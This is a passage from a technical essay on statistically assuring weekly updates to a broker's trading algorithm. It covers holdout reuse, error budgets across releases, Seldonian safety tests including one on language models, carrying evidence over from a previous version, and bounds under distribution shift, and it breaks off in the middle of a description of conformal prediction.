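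That rule would be too strict for the broker. If its 1,000 settings are equally good, the winner's later rank is random and the PBO is around 50%, even if all of them are excellent. A high PBO shows that the selection added little, not that the chosen version is bad. The estimate also needs the results of every candidate, including those that performed badly.

### Correcting a result for the number of trials

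Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrected an individual result for selection. Their measure extends an earlier one, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which López de Prado (2017) explains in *The Sharp Razor*. It is the confidence that a strategy's true ratio exceeds a benchmark SR*:

confidence = Z[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² / 4)].

Here Z is the cumulative normal distribution, SR is the measured ratio and n is the number of returns. The skewness s is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis k rises above 3 as the tails get fatter. Negative skewness and kurtosis above 3 both make a good ratio less convincing.

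In López de Prado's example, a fund has 24 monthly returns with a Sharpe ratio of 0.458, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The confidence that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero is 91.3%. If the returns were normally distributed, that confidence would be 98.2%.

The deflated version raises the benchmark from zero to the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck. Calculating it requires the number of independent trials and the variance of their ratios, according to CAIA, an association of investment analysts. Suppose the fund was the best of 10 strategies whose measured ratios differ only through random error, with a standard deviation of 0.204. The benchmark becomes 0.204 × E(10), or 0.32, and the confidence falls to about 66%. If the fund was the best of 100, the confidence falls to about 43%.

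This correction is sensible for average performance but does much less for extreme behaviour. The skewness and kurtosis are calculated from the same record as the returns, so they don't reflect disasters that have not yet happened.

### Reusing held-out data

The usual defence against selection is to set aside some data, called a holdout, and test only the chosen version on it. This works only once, because if a version fails and the developers adjust it until it passes, they have fitted it to the holdout, and passing is no longer independent evidence. In finance, the holdout may not be independent even at the start. Bailey and colleagues point out that experienced researchers know how markets moved in the held-out period and may unintentionally design for it.

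*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. The researchers generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label of +1 or −1, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the points for training and the other half as the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign on both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%.

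Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout.

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program calculates its average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. The program compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
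4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering and the analyst needs a new holdout.

The analyst learns so little about the holdout that fitting to it becomes very difficult. The number of questions the analyst can ask can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout if few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

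Thresholdout suits quantities such as accuracy, where an error of a few percentage points is tolerable. The required holdout grows at least in proportion to 1/τ², where τ is the tolerable error. To check a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the broker would need a τ of at most 0.0001 and so a holdout of well over 100 million orders, compared with 30,000 orders for a single test under the 3/p rule.

### Error allowances across updates

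Suppose instead that the broker collects fresh data to test every version, and each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing its test. In the worst case, every version is unacceptable. The chance that at least one passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, but that sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, so the bound no longer rules anything out. If the tests are independent, the actual chance is 64% after 20 updates and 99.4% after 100.

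The broker can fix this by allowing less error at each update. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, it can set the allowance for update i to

δᵢ = 0.05 × (6/π²) / i², or about 0.0304 / i².

The total then never exceeds 5%, however many updates there are. Update i requires ln(1/δᵢ)/p failure-free tests, or about (3.5 + 2 ln i)/p.

| Update | Chance that an unacceptable version passes | Failure-free tests | Tests if p is 1 in 10,000 |
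|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.5/p | 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 8.1/p | 81,000 |
| 52 | 0.0011% | 11.4/p | 114,000 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 12.7/p | 127,000 |

By the 100th update, the broker needs about four times as many tests as the 3/p rule requires for a version tested alone. That is a modest increase for a guarantee that covers every release. Getting fresh data for each update is harder. The first 100 updates require about 10.8 million orders in total, and the broker would take a century to receive that many. Its five computers could simulate them in 25 days, so the scheme is practical only if the broker trusts its simulator.

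A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, suggests a way to reuse real orders. The broker keeps one holdout secret, tells the developers only whether each version passed, and retires the holdout at the third failure. The developers' choices can depend on the holdout only through the sequence of passes and failures. Over 100 updates, 166,750 sequences with at most two failures could precede a test. Dividing the 5% equally among them raises the required number of orders to about 15/p, so a single holdout of 150,000 orders could serve all 100 updates.

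Developers cannot see which order caused a failure, even though that is the most useful information the test produces. The holdout also ages, so a version that passes in the second year has been tested only on orders from before the first year.

A broker might reasonably accept less than a guarantee over all updates. An unacceptable version with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000 has about an 18% chance of behaving extremely during a week in service. A firm that could survive one such event may care mainly about how many of its weeks are bad, which the 5% allowance per update already limits, but a firm that one event would bankrupt needs the shrinking allowance.

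Medical software has a related problem called bio-creep, in which each version is slightly worse than the last but not by enough to fail a comparison. If the broker accepted versions whose pfd was up to 10% higher than their predecessor's, a year of weekly updates could raise the pfd 142-fold. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not guarantee an error rate. Policies that did guarantee one controlled bio-creep and still approved useful changes. They relied partly on alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of an error budget and each success restores some of it.

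*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that this kind of error control holds only if the data are independent and all come from the same distribution. The broker can avoid bio-creep more simply by testing every version against one fixed limit.

### Learning algorithms with a built-in safety test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed making the safety test part of the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a quantity g that is positive when a version behaves unacceptably, and chooses a permitted error δ. The designer must then ensure that

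P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the version that the algorithm a produces from random data D. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the user can keep the existing version.

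If the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the broker reruns it on the same data with new settings until it returns a candidate, the broker has reused the holdout and δ no longer limits the error. A broker that runs the algorithm every week also has to reduce δ at each update.

Thomas and colleagues first used the method to limit unfair predictions. They predicted 43,303 Brazilian students' average grades in their first three semesters at university from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. The researchers also predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced five definitions of fairness in this task over 250 trials, while two existing fairness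 methods each violated at least one.

### Testing a new version on the old version's records

High-confidence off-policy evaluation estimates how a new version would perform from data that the old version produced, and puts a confidence bound on the estimate. It uses importance sampling, with the two versions' action probabilities in place of the two distributions of test cases. If the old version took actions a₁ to a_T in a recorded case, the weight of that case is

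w = the product over t of P(new version takes aₜ) / P(old version takes aₜ),

where both probabilities are for the situation at time t. The estimate is the average of w times the recorded outcome. Unlike a backtest, this method does not require anyone to guess how the market would have reacted, because every recorded action has its real consequences attached.

It does require the old version to have acted partly at random and to have sometimes done what the new one would do. Suppose the broker's old version flips a coin before each of 20 child orders to decide whether to trade quickly or slowly, and the new version always trades slowly. Only about one parent order in a million has 20 slow choices, and it gets a weight of about a million, while all the others get zero. If the new version can take an action that the old one never took, the records contain no evidence about that action.

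Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Two settings determined the dose before each meal, and the old policy picked both at random each day from a range a doctor might choose. The algorithm considered 27 narrower policies, each covering a quarter of that range. About a quarter of the recorded days therefore had a weight of 4 for any one policy, and the rest had a weight of zero. The constraint was that low blood sugar, which can cause a coma, must not become more common, with δ set to 5%.

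The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a new policy after one month of data and always did after about five. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar more common. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often did when data were scarce, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. By the 3/p rule, 200 trials without a violation support a violation rate below about 1.5%, within the permitted 5%. But the trials all used the same simulated patient, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work for other people.

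High blood sugar often became more common because g did not restrict it. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### A safety test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used human judgements to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained each language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, with a safety margin to make it more likely to pass the final test.

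With δ at 10%, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model and found no unsafe results when they checked them on a large separate dataset. This evidence is limited because 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can stop an unsafe one.

Another experiment compared the Seldonian method with Safe RLHF, which has a similar constraint but no final test, at five increasingly strict limits. The Seldonian method, using 4,000 samples for its safety test, met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each comparison was a single run.

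Even so, the harm model classed between 1% and 3% of the new models' responses as unsafe. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average harm score. It also assumes that the mix of users' prompts stays the same after release.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the framework to agents that work in teams, where g can count expected collisions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a version trained by someone else's algorithm. A broker that buys its algorithm from a vendor could still run the safety test by itself, but could only accept or reject the algorithm.

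### Writing extreme behaviour into the test

If g is the average loss per order minus a tolerable amount, a version that loses 100,000 on a rare order can still pass easily. The Massachusetts group behind much of this work has also developed a method for bounding the variance of outcomes (listed among the 2021 publications on UMass' *AI Safety Research* page), but variance is a poor guide to extreme losses too.

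The broker can instead score each order 1 if its loss exceeds 50,000 and 0 otherwise. The average score is the probability of extreme behaviour, and g is that probability minus the tolerable pfd, p. Thomas and colleagues suggest this scoring for any behaviour that the user can recognise but not easily measure.

The choice of confidence bound then matters a great deal. Many Seldonian experiments, including those on language models, use Student's t-test, whose bound is

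average + t × (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of test cases and t depends on δ. The formula assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for common outcomes in large samples. But if none of the broker's test orders is extreme, every score is 0, the standard deviation is 0, and the bound on the pfd is 0 as well. The version would pass after ten orders.

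Hoeffding's inequality does not assume normality and needs only a known range of scores. If no test fails, it requires ln(1/δ)/(2p²) tests, or about 150 million for a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, acknowledged that algorithms with strict guarantees tend to need impractical amounts of data. For a simple count of failures, the 3/p rule also gives a strict guarantee and needs only 30,000 tests, so it is the better choice for the broker.

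Even the best bound is limited by the amount of data. If the broker splits a year's 104,000 orders in half, the safety test has 52,000 and can show at best that the pfd is below about 1 in 17,000. If the broker writes a limit of 1 in a million into g, the algorithm will return "no solution found" every week, however safe its candidates are. The other half will probably contain no extreme losses either, so the algorithm will have no examples to learn from and will choose candidates on average performance alone.

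## Carrying evidence over from the previous version

Most of the tests described so far do not use the previous version's record as evidence about Monday's version. Suppose the previous version, A, has handled a year of orders without any extreme behaviour, and its replacement, B, differs from it by only ten lines of code. (These are not the two versions compared earlier.)

Strictly, version A's record concerns a different program, but discarding a year of evidence because ten lines changed seems wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that a small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, but it is hard to decide how much it should count.

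### What "no worse" means

Let X_A and X_B be the unknown pfds of the two versions for the same type of failure, here extreme behaviour. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, define confidence that B is "no worse than the existing system" as

P(X_B ≤ X_A) = c.

If c is 99%, the assessor is 99% sure that the change did not raise the pfd. This confidence applies only to the failure in question, not to average performance.

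Two older arguments resemble this one. One, the proven-in-use argument, uses a product's good record in one place as evidence that it will work in another. Salako and colleagues describe IEC 61508 as requiring that the record come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so experience with a slightly different version doesn't count. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for recorded hours of use, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and revision records for the device's software. A broker that releases weekly would have only a week of experience with each revision.

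The other argument is substantial equivalence, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for many medical devices of low or moderate risk. The manufacturer compares its new device with one already on the market. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls this standard comparative, whereas the highest-risk devices need an independent demonstration of safety. A comparison is only as reassuring as the older device, and since 1976 the FDA has stopped manufacturers from using 1,758 devices as the basis for one. Neither argument gives a probability that the new situation is at least as safe as the old one.

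### The bound when A's failure rate is known

Suppose the broker somehow knows that A's pfd is exactly p_A. The expected pfd of B is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and it equals the chance that B fails on its next order. With probability c, B is no worse than A, so its pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c, B is worse, and nothing in the assumptions limits how much worse, so its pfd could be as high as 1. Therefore

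expected pfd of B ≤ c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

If p_A is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, the bound is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. The 1% doubt about the change contributes 0.01 of this, and A's failure rate contributes only 0.0001. Even if A never failed, the bound would still be 1 in 100. To lower it to 1 in 5,000, the broker would need to be 99.99% sure of the change.

Doubt about A raises the bound. If the broker is only 95% sure that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, the worst-case calculation subtracts the 5% doubt from c, giving a bound of 1 − 0.94 × 0.9999, or about 1 in 17.

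These bounds are so high because they allow for a version that fails on every order, which a very short test would expose. Littlewood and colleagues also calculated the worst case after B has passed some tests. Applied to the broker, with p_A known and c at 99%, their method gives these results:

| Orders B has handled without failure | Highest expected pfd of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 |
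| 1,000 | 1 in 9,600 |

So a good record for A is useful only when combined with some testing of B. Further testing adds almost nothing, because the bound can never fall below p_A. The assumptions allow B to be only as good as A, and even a million clean orders would not rule that out. The broker can get a bound below p_A only if it has reason to believe that A itself may be much better than 1 in 10,000.

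### Where confidence in a change comes from

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone putting a number on c. They suggested that an assessor could set it at 50% for a bug fix, because attempts to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. This value is cautious, but it gives a bound of slightly over 1 in 2 for the untested version.

The broker could instead estimate c from its own history. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, 18 harmless changes out of 18 would justify 95% confidence that the next will be harmless, and 98 out of 98 would justify 99%. At one release a week, 98 changes take nearly two years. But the broker would have to know that each change had been harmless, and detecting a rise in pfd from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes far more orders than any version handles in its week of service. In practice the broker will notice only the harmful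 changes that cause visible trouble, so it will overestimate c.

### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

Suppose the broker is certain that B is no worse than A, so it uses its beliefs about A's pfd as the prior for B and updates them with B's test results. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this can be too optimistic, even though the prior gives B no credit for being better than A.

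To see why, suppose there is a 90% chance that A is good, with a pfd of 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with a pfd of 1 in 100. The developers' change makes no difference if A is good but cuts the pfd to 1 in 1,000 if A is bad, so B is never worse than A. B then handles 1,000 orders without failure.

| | Using A's distribution for B | Using B's true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is the bad kind, before the test | 10% | 10% |
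| Chance that the bad kind passes 1,000 orders | 0.004% | 37% |
| Chance that B is the bad kind, after the test | 0.0005% | 4.0% |
| Expected pfd after the test | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

A version that fails once in 100 orders almost never passes the test, so when B passes, a broker that uses A's distribution concludes that B must be the good kind. But the change made the bad kind more likely to pass without making it good, so a clean result is weaker evidence that B is good than the broker thinks. A's distribution was the cautious choice before the test, and it became optimistic only when the broker updated it on the result.

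The error can grow as evidence accumulates. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, A's pfd averages 1 in 1,000 and B is certainly no worse. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the conservative expected pfd for B is 1 in 38,000, while using A's distribution for B would give 1 in 112,000.

### How a better record for A can lower confidence in B

An assessor often wants to know how confident to be that B's pfd is below a required limit, rather than B's expected pfd. Salako and colleagues studied this using CBI, which uses the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. They found that A's record can lower the assessor's confidence in B.

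Suppose the broker requires a pfd below 1 in 10,000. Before seeing any operation, it is 90% confident in each version's pfd being at most 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that B is no worse than A. The most pessimistic prior then divides the probability among four possibilities:

- 85%: both versions have a pfd of 1 in 100,000.
- 5%: A always fails, and B has a pfd of 1 in 100,000.
- 5%: both versions have a pfd just above 1 in 10,000.
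- 5%: A never fails, and B has a pfd just above 1 in 10,000.

B is acceptable in the first two cases, which gives the initial 90%. Salako and colleagues' formula shows what happens as A's clean record grows while B is still untested.

| Orders A has handled without failure | Lowest confidence that B is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 22,000 (11 weeks) | 92.5% |
| 104,000 (1 year) | 85.7% |
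| 520,000 (5 years) | 8.6% |

A's first success lowers confidence slightly, because it rules out the case in which A always fails and B is good. Over the next few months, the record makes it unlikely that A's pfd is as high as 1 in 10,000, and confidence rises. After that, the main question is whether A fails once in 100,000 orders or never. With a pfd of 1 in 100,000, A would have only about a 0.6% chance of running for five years without failure, so the evidence increasingly favours a perfect A, which this prior always pairs with an unacceptable B.

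With the same two confidence levels, the turning point in a vehicle example from Salako and colleagues came at about 460 million failure-free miles. Past that point, the more failure-free miles the old vehicle has driven, the more miles the new one needs to drive.

Few people would believe that B must be bad if A is excellent. As Salako and Muhammad point out, the pessimistic priors in CBI represent the worst interpretation of what the assessor believes, not the belief itself. The problem arises because the assessor stated the 95% as an overall figure. This leaves a 5% chance that B is worse, without specifying how that chance depends on A's quality, so the worst case puts some or all of it where A is best.

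Salako and colleagues recommend treating such an absurd prior as a sign that the assessor may have left out something they know. The assessor can then add the missing belief if evidence supports it. Salako and colleagues warn that picking whichever assumption gives the highest confidence would be unethical and dangerous.

### Unconditional improvement

The missing belief is often that the change helps, or at least does no harm, however good A already was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this unconditional improvement. It requires

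P(X_B ≤ X_A | X_A lies in I) = c

for every interval I in which A's pfd might lie. The 5% doubt now applies equally to excellent and poor versions of A, so the worst case can no longer gather it all where A is excellent. Evidence that A is very good then becomes evidence that B is too.

Let p be the required pfd and ε the stricter level that the assessor has some prior confidence each version meets. As A's clean record grows without limit, the lowest confidence that B meets p, after n clean demands on B, approaches

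c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n].

This is the CBI formula for a single system, except that confidence in the change replaces prior confidence in the system. For c = 95%, p = 1 in 10,000, ε = 1 in 100,000 and n = 10,000, the calculation is

0.95 × 0.905 / (0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.368) = 97.9%.

Without A's record, the broker would start from its 90% prior confidence in B, and the same 10,000 clean orders would raise that to 95.7%. It would need about 8,300 more clean orders to reach 97.9%. So in this example, even an infinitely long clean record for A saves only about 8,300 orders of testing B, or four weeks of trading.

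If B has no record of its own, n is zero and the formula reduces to c. A's record alone can therefore raise confidence in B no higher than c, the confidence in the change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a broker or regulator satisfied with 95% confidence could in theory skip testing B. Confidence in B would then depend entirely on whether the 95% figure was right.

A's record adds most when c is well above the prior confidence in B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect this to be common because, in their experience, an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, and machine-learning systems quite often fail more than their developers would like.

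### Which changes qualify

An added safety monitor is the clearest case. Suppose B is A plus a separate check that blocks any purchase above the client's order. If the check works as intended and does not disturb the rest of the algorithm, every order on which B buys too much is one on which A would have done so too. If F_A and F_B are the sets of orders on which each version fails in this way, F_B is contained in F_A, so

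pfd of B = the sum of Q(x) over F_B ≤ the sum of Q(x) over F_A = pfd of A.

This holds whatever A's pfd is, and nobody needs to know which orders are in either set. Some doubt remains because the check could have a design fault. It could also cause a different type of failure, such as blocking a legitimate purchase that the client urgently needs, and the broker needs a separate argument about failures of that type.

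A bug fix may also qualify. If the developers fix the duplicate-order fault by making the algorithm check a slow order's status with the exchange before resending it, they remove one cause of failure, whatever other faults A has. The broker's doubt should reflect how often similar fixes have introduced worse faults.

A complete rewrite usually doesn't qualify, even if the developers use better methods. Statistics may show that 95% of programs written the new way are at least as reliable as those written the old way, but that figure describes programs in general. If A turned out exceptionally well, a typical product of the better method may not match it. For a rewrite, the broker can claim only the overall 95%, and a very long record for A may reasonably lead the broker to doubt that B is as good.

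Retraining is even harder to defend. When the broker refits its price model, thousands of weights change together, and the new version may handle some orders better and others worse. Nothing in the process keeps F_B inside F_A. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that a change meant to improve an autonomous vehicle's performance may not improve its safety. A retrained model could meet that condition, but the broker would usually have no way to show that it does.

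The broker may be able to avoid the problem by relying on a part that retraining doesn't change, such as a fixed limit on purchases. Popov notes that using an unchanged part's record this way requires a model of how the system's parts fit together, and that a prior is then even harder to justify. The prior is easiest to justify when the fixed part can prevent the failure by itself.

Another option is to measure the change directly. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running successive versions on random operational inputs and updating the old reliability estimate according to how their behaviour differs. B can fail on an order that A handled safely only if the two versions act differently, so

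pfd of B ≤ pfd of A + P(A and B act differently).

If a bug fix affects one order in 1,000, testers who run 30,000 random orders need to examine by hand only the roughly 30 that changed. A retrained price model may change the timing of nearly every child order, in which case reusing evidence from the previous version saves little work.

### Many updates in a row

With weekly releases, no single version builds the long record that these results require. To use a year of experience, the broker has to link this Monday's version to all the versions before it.

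Suppose the broker is 95% confident in each of 52 successive changes, and its doubts are independent. The chance that none of the changes raised the pfd is 0.95^52, or about 7%. To be 95% confident in the whole chain, the broker would need about 99.9% confidence in each change. Later improvements might offset some of the harmful changes, but the broker could not count on that without further evidence.

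Comparing the latest version directly with one that served for a long time, or that the broker tested heavily, avoids compounding the doubts about each update in between. But the two versions may differ in hundreds of places, which makes it harder to argue that the newer one is no worse. The comparison works best if most updates don't change the safety-related code. Littlewood and colleagues left the use of several past versions to future work. Two years later, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues described their results for a single change as a first step towards handling many.

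### Confidence that a version has no faults

If the broker believes that A may be entirely free of the relevant faults, B's expected pfd no longer has a floor. With confidence θ that A is fault-free and confidence c that B is no worse, the chance that both are fault-free is at least θ + c − 1. Clean tests of B then make this increasingly likely.

In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. After B handles 10,000 demands without a failure, its expected pfd could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of being fault-free, that upper bound falls to 1 in 27,000. That belief might be reasonable for a short routine that compares two numbers, but would be hard to justify for a whole trading algorithm.

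*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combined prior confidence in fault-freeness with the operating record of the old version, A, and confidence in the change. It found that the old record can add substantially to trust in the new version, mostly while the new version has little experience of its own. The benefit was limited and depended on how strong the analysis of the change was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou's doctoral thesis, *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024), examined more generally how far assessors should discount evidence from before a change. It found that assuming unconditional improvement gives less pessimistic results than earlier assumptions in a broad range of practical situations.

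*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to a system that stays the same while its surroundings change. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely through autumn and winter in one city and will drive there in spring and summer. If weather and traffic data support the belief that the new season is no more dangerous, the assessor can count the winter record as partial evidence. The paper states this belief as an overall probability, as the 2021 work does, so a very long winter record could in principle produce the same paradox. It leaves software updates that coincide with a change of conditions to future work, but the broker faces that combination whenever it releases a new version into a changing market.

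## When operating conditions differ from test conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's test conditions and its operating conditions. Most of the bounds in earlier sections assume there is none. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a constant accident rate may apply to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. When a broker releases a new version into a live market every Monday, both the system and its conditions change.

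### Four kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The broker might face such a shift when a new client places orders five times the usual size.

In a concept shift, the same input calls for a different response than it did before. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller that counts the cars in each lane. If the pattern of traffic changes, the same count may be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes. Similarly, suppose a broker's algorithm resends an order when one exchange doesn't respond, because silence used to mean that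 the exchange had lost the order. If silence means after an upgrade that the order is waiting in a queue, resending it buys the shares twice.

Conditions can also be wholly new, as when an exchange introduces a type of trading halt that no test case resembles.

The algorithm may itself cause the shift by changing how others behave. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this performative drift and gives the example of a hospital triage system that alters which patients arrive. If the broker's algorithm buys at regular intervals, other traders may learn to buy just before it and sell to it at a higher price. Their reaction may grow as the algorithm handles more orders.

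These categories depend partly on how the assessor describes a condition. If the description of an order includes the exchange's software version, the upgrade creates a new condition instead of changing the right response to an old one.

### A bound on failures in use

Let Q_test(x) be the probability of condition x in testing, Q_use(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the algorithm fails in that condition. Suppose that no tested condition is more than W times as common in use as in testing, and that a share e of use consists of conditions the tests could never have drawn. Then

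failure probability in use = sum of Q_use(x) f(x) over tested x + sum of Q_use(x) f(x) over untested x

≤ W × sum of Q_test(x) f(x) over tested x + e

= W × p + e,

where p is the failure probability in testing. The second line replaces Q_use(x) with W × Q_test(x) for tested conditions, and assumes that the algorithm fails on every untested one. Researchers on machine learning have derived many bounds of this general form, in which the error in use is at most the tested error plus some measure of shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is a recent example.

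Suppose the broker has shown that p is below 1 in a million, W is 50 and e is 1 in 1,000. The bound is

50 × 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.00105,

or about 1 in 950. The untested share accounts for 95% of it. At 104,000 orders a year, the test result alone would allow about one extreme event in ten years, whereas the bound allows 109 in one year. Further testing in the same conditions would barely help, because the bound would still be 1 in 1,000 if p were zero.

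The two terms are pessimistic to different degrees. The first can be exact, as in the earlier example of the duplicate-order fault. Long delays became 200 times more common when the exchange was overloaded, so W is 200, and the pfd did rise 200-fold. The second term is probably far too high for most algorithms, since few would behave extremely on every unfamiliar order. If the broker could show that at most 1% of untested orders would lead to extreme behaviour, the bound would fall to about 1 in 17,000. The broker would need something like an analysis of the code to show this, because the tests cannot.

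The derivation also assumes that f(x) is the same in testing and in use, so it covers covariate shift and new conditions but not concept shift. The assessor can handle concept shift only by describing conditions in enough detail that the changed ones count as untested, and to do that the assessor must know what might change.

### How W and e could be known

To estimate W, the broker can sort orders into classes, such as large orders on days when the exchange is slow, and compare each class's share of the tests with its share of recent live orders. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class occurs in operation and using the model to reweight existing test results. W is difficult to estimate because it is the largest ratio over all classes, and that ratio often belongs to a rare class with very few observations.

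The broker can avoid forecasting W by dividing its tests equally among classes of cases. With 50 classes, each makes up 2% of the tests and at most 100% of use, so W cannot exceed 50 however the mix of classes changes, provided that the mix within each class stays the same.

No such design fixes e. The broker can check whether its simulator could have produced each live order. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 consecutive orders that pass support the claim that e is below 1 in 1,000. But those orders come from only seven or eight trading days, and they provide no evidence about a type of halt that the exchange introduces next month. Showing that e is below 1 in a million would take 29 years.

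The value of e also depends on how finely the broker describes conditions. If the description includes every detail, no live order matches a test case and e is 100%, while if it puts all orders in one class, e is zero. A useful description puts two orders in the same class only if the algorithm is about equally likely to fail on both, and deciding that takes judgement about the code as well as the market.

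Once the broker has its classes, it can update its estimate as the market changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates a class's failure probability after t failure-free tests as 1/(t + 2), then multiplies it by the class's current share of use. Suppose the broker has run about 30,000 tests for normal days and 1,000 for overloaded ones, all without failure. If overloaded days supply 0.1% of orders, the total estimate is about 1 in 29,000. If their share rises to 5%, the estimate worsens to about 1 in 12,000, although no test has failed. The broker would need about 18,000 more failure-free tests on overloaded days to return the estimate to 1 in 29,000.

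### Reweighting old results

Reweighting applies the importance-sampling formula to tests the broker has already run, weighting each one by Q_use(x)/Q_test(x). The weighted failure rate is correct on average if the broker knows this ratio, every condition that occurs in use could have come up in testing, and the chance of failure in each condition is the same in use as in testing.

When no test has failed, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights. Reweighting can still show how much less the tests are worth. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of tests is

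(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose that 1% of 30,000 tests took place in busy conditions, which now make up half of use. Each busy test has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so the effective number of tests is only about 1,190. Even this number overstates the evidence about rare failures. With 1,190 tests, the 3/p rule would give a bound of about 1 in 400. But the 300 busy tests cannot rule out a 1% failure rate in busy conditions, which would mean 1 in 200 overall. The W bound also gives 1 in 200.

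### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. The broker could use it to predict a range for each parent order's loss, and hold back any order whose range extends beyond the 50,000 limit. The simplest form has three steps.

1. Fit the model on one set of past orders, and use it to predict the results of n others.
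2. Sort the n prediction errors by size. For 90% coverage and n = 999, take the 900th smallest.
3. For a new order, add that error to the prediction and subtract it from the prediction to get the two ends of the range.

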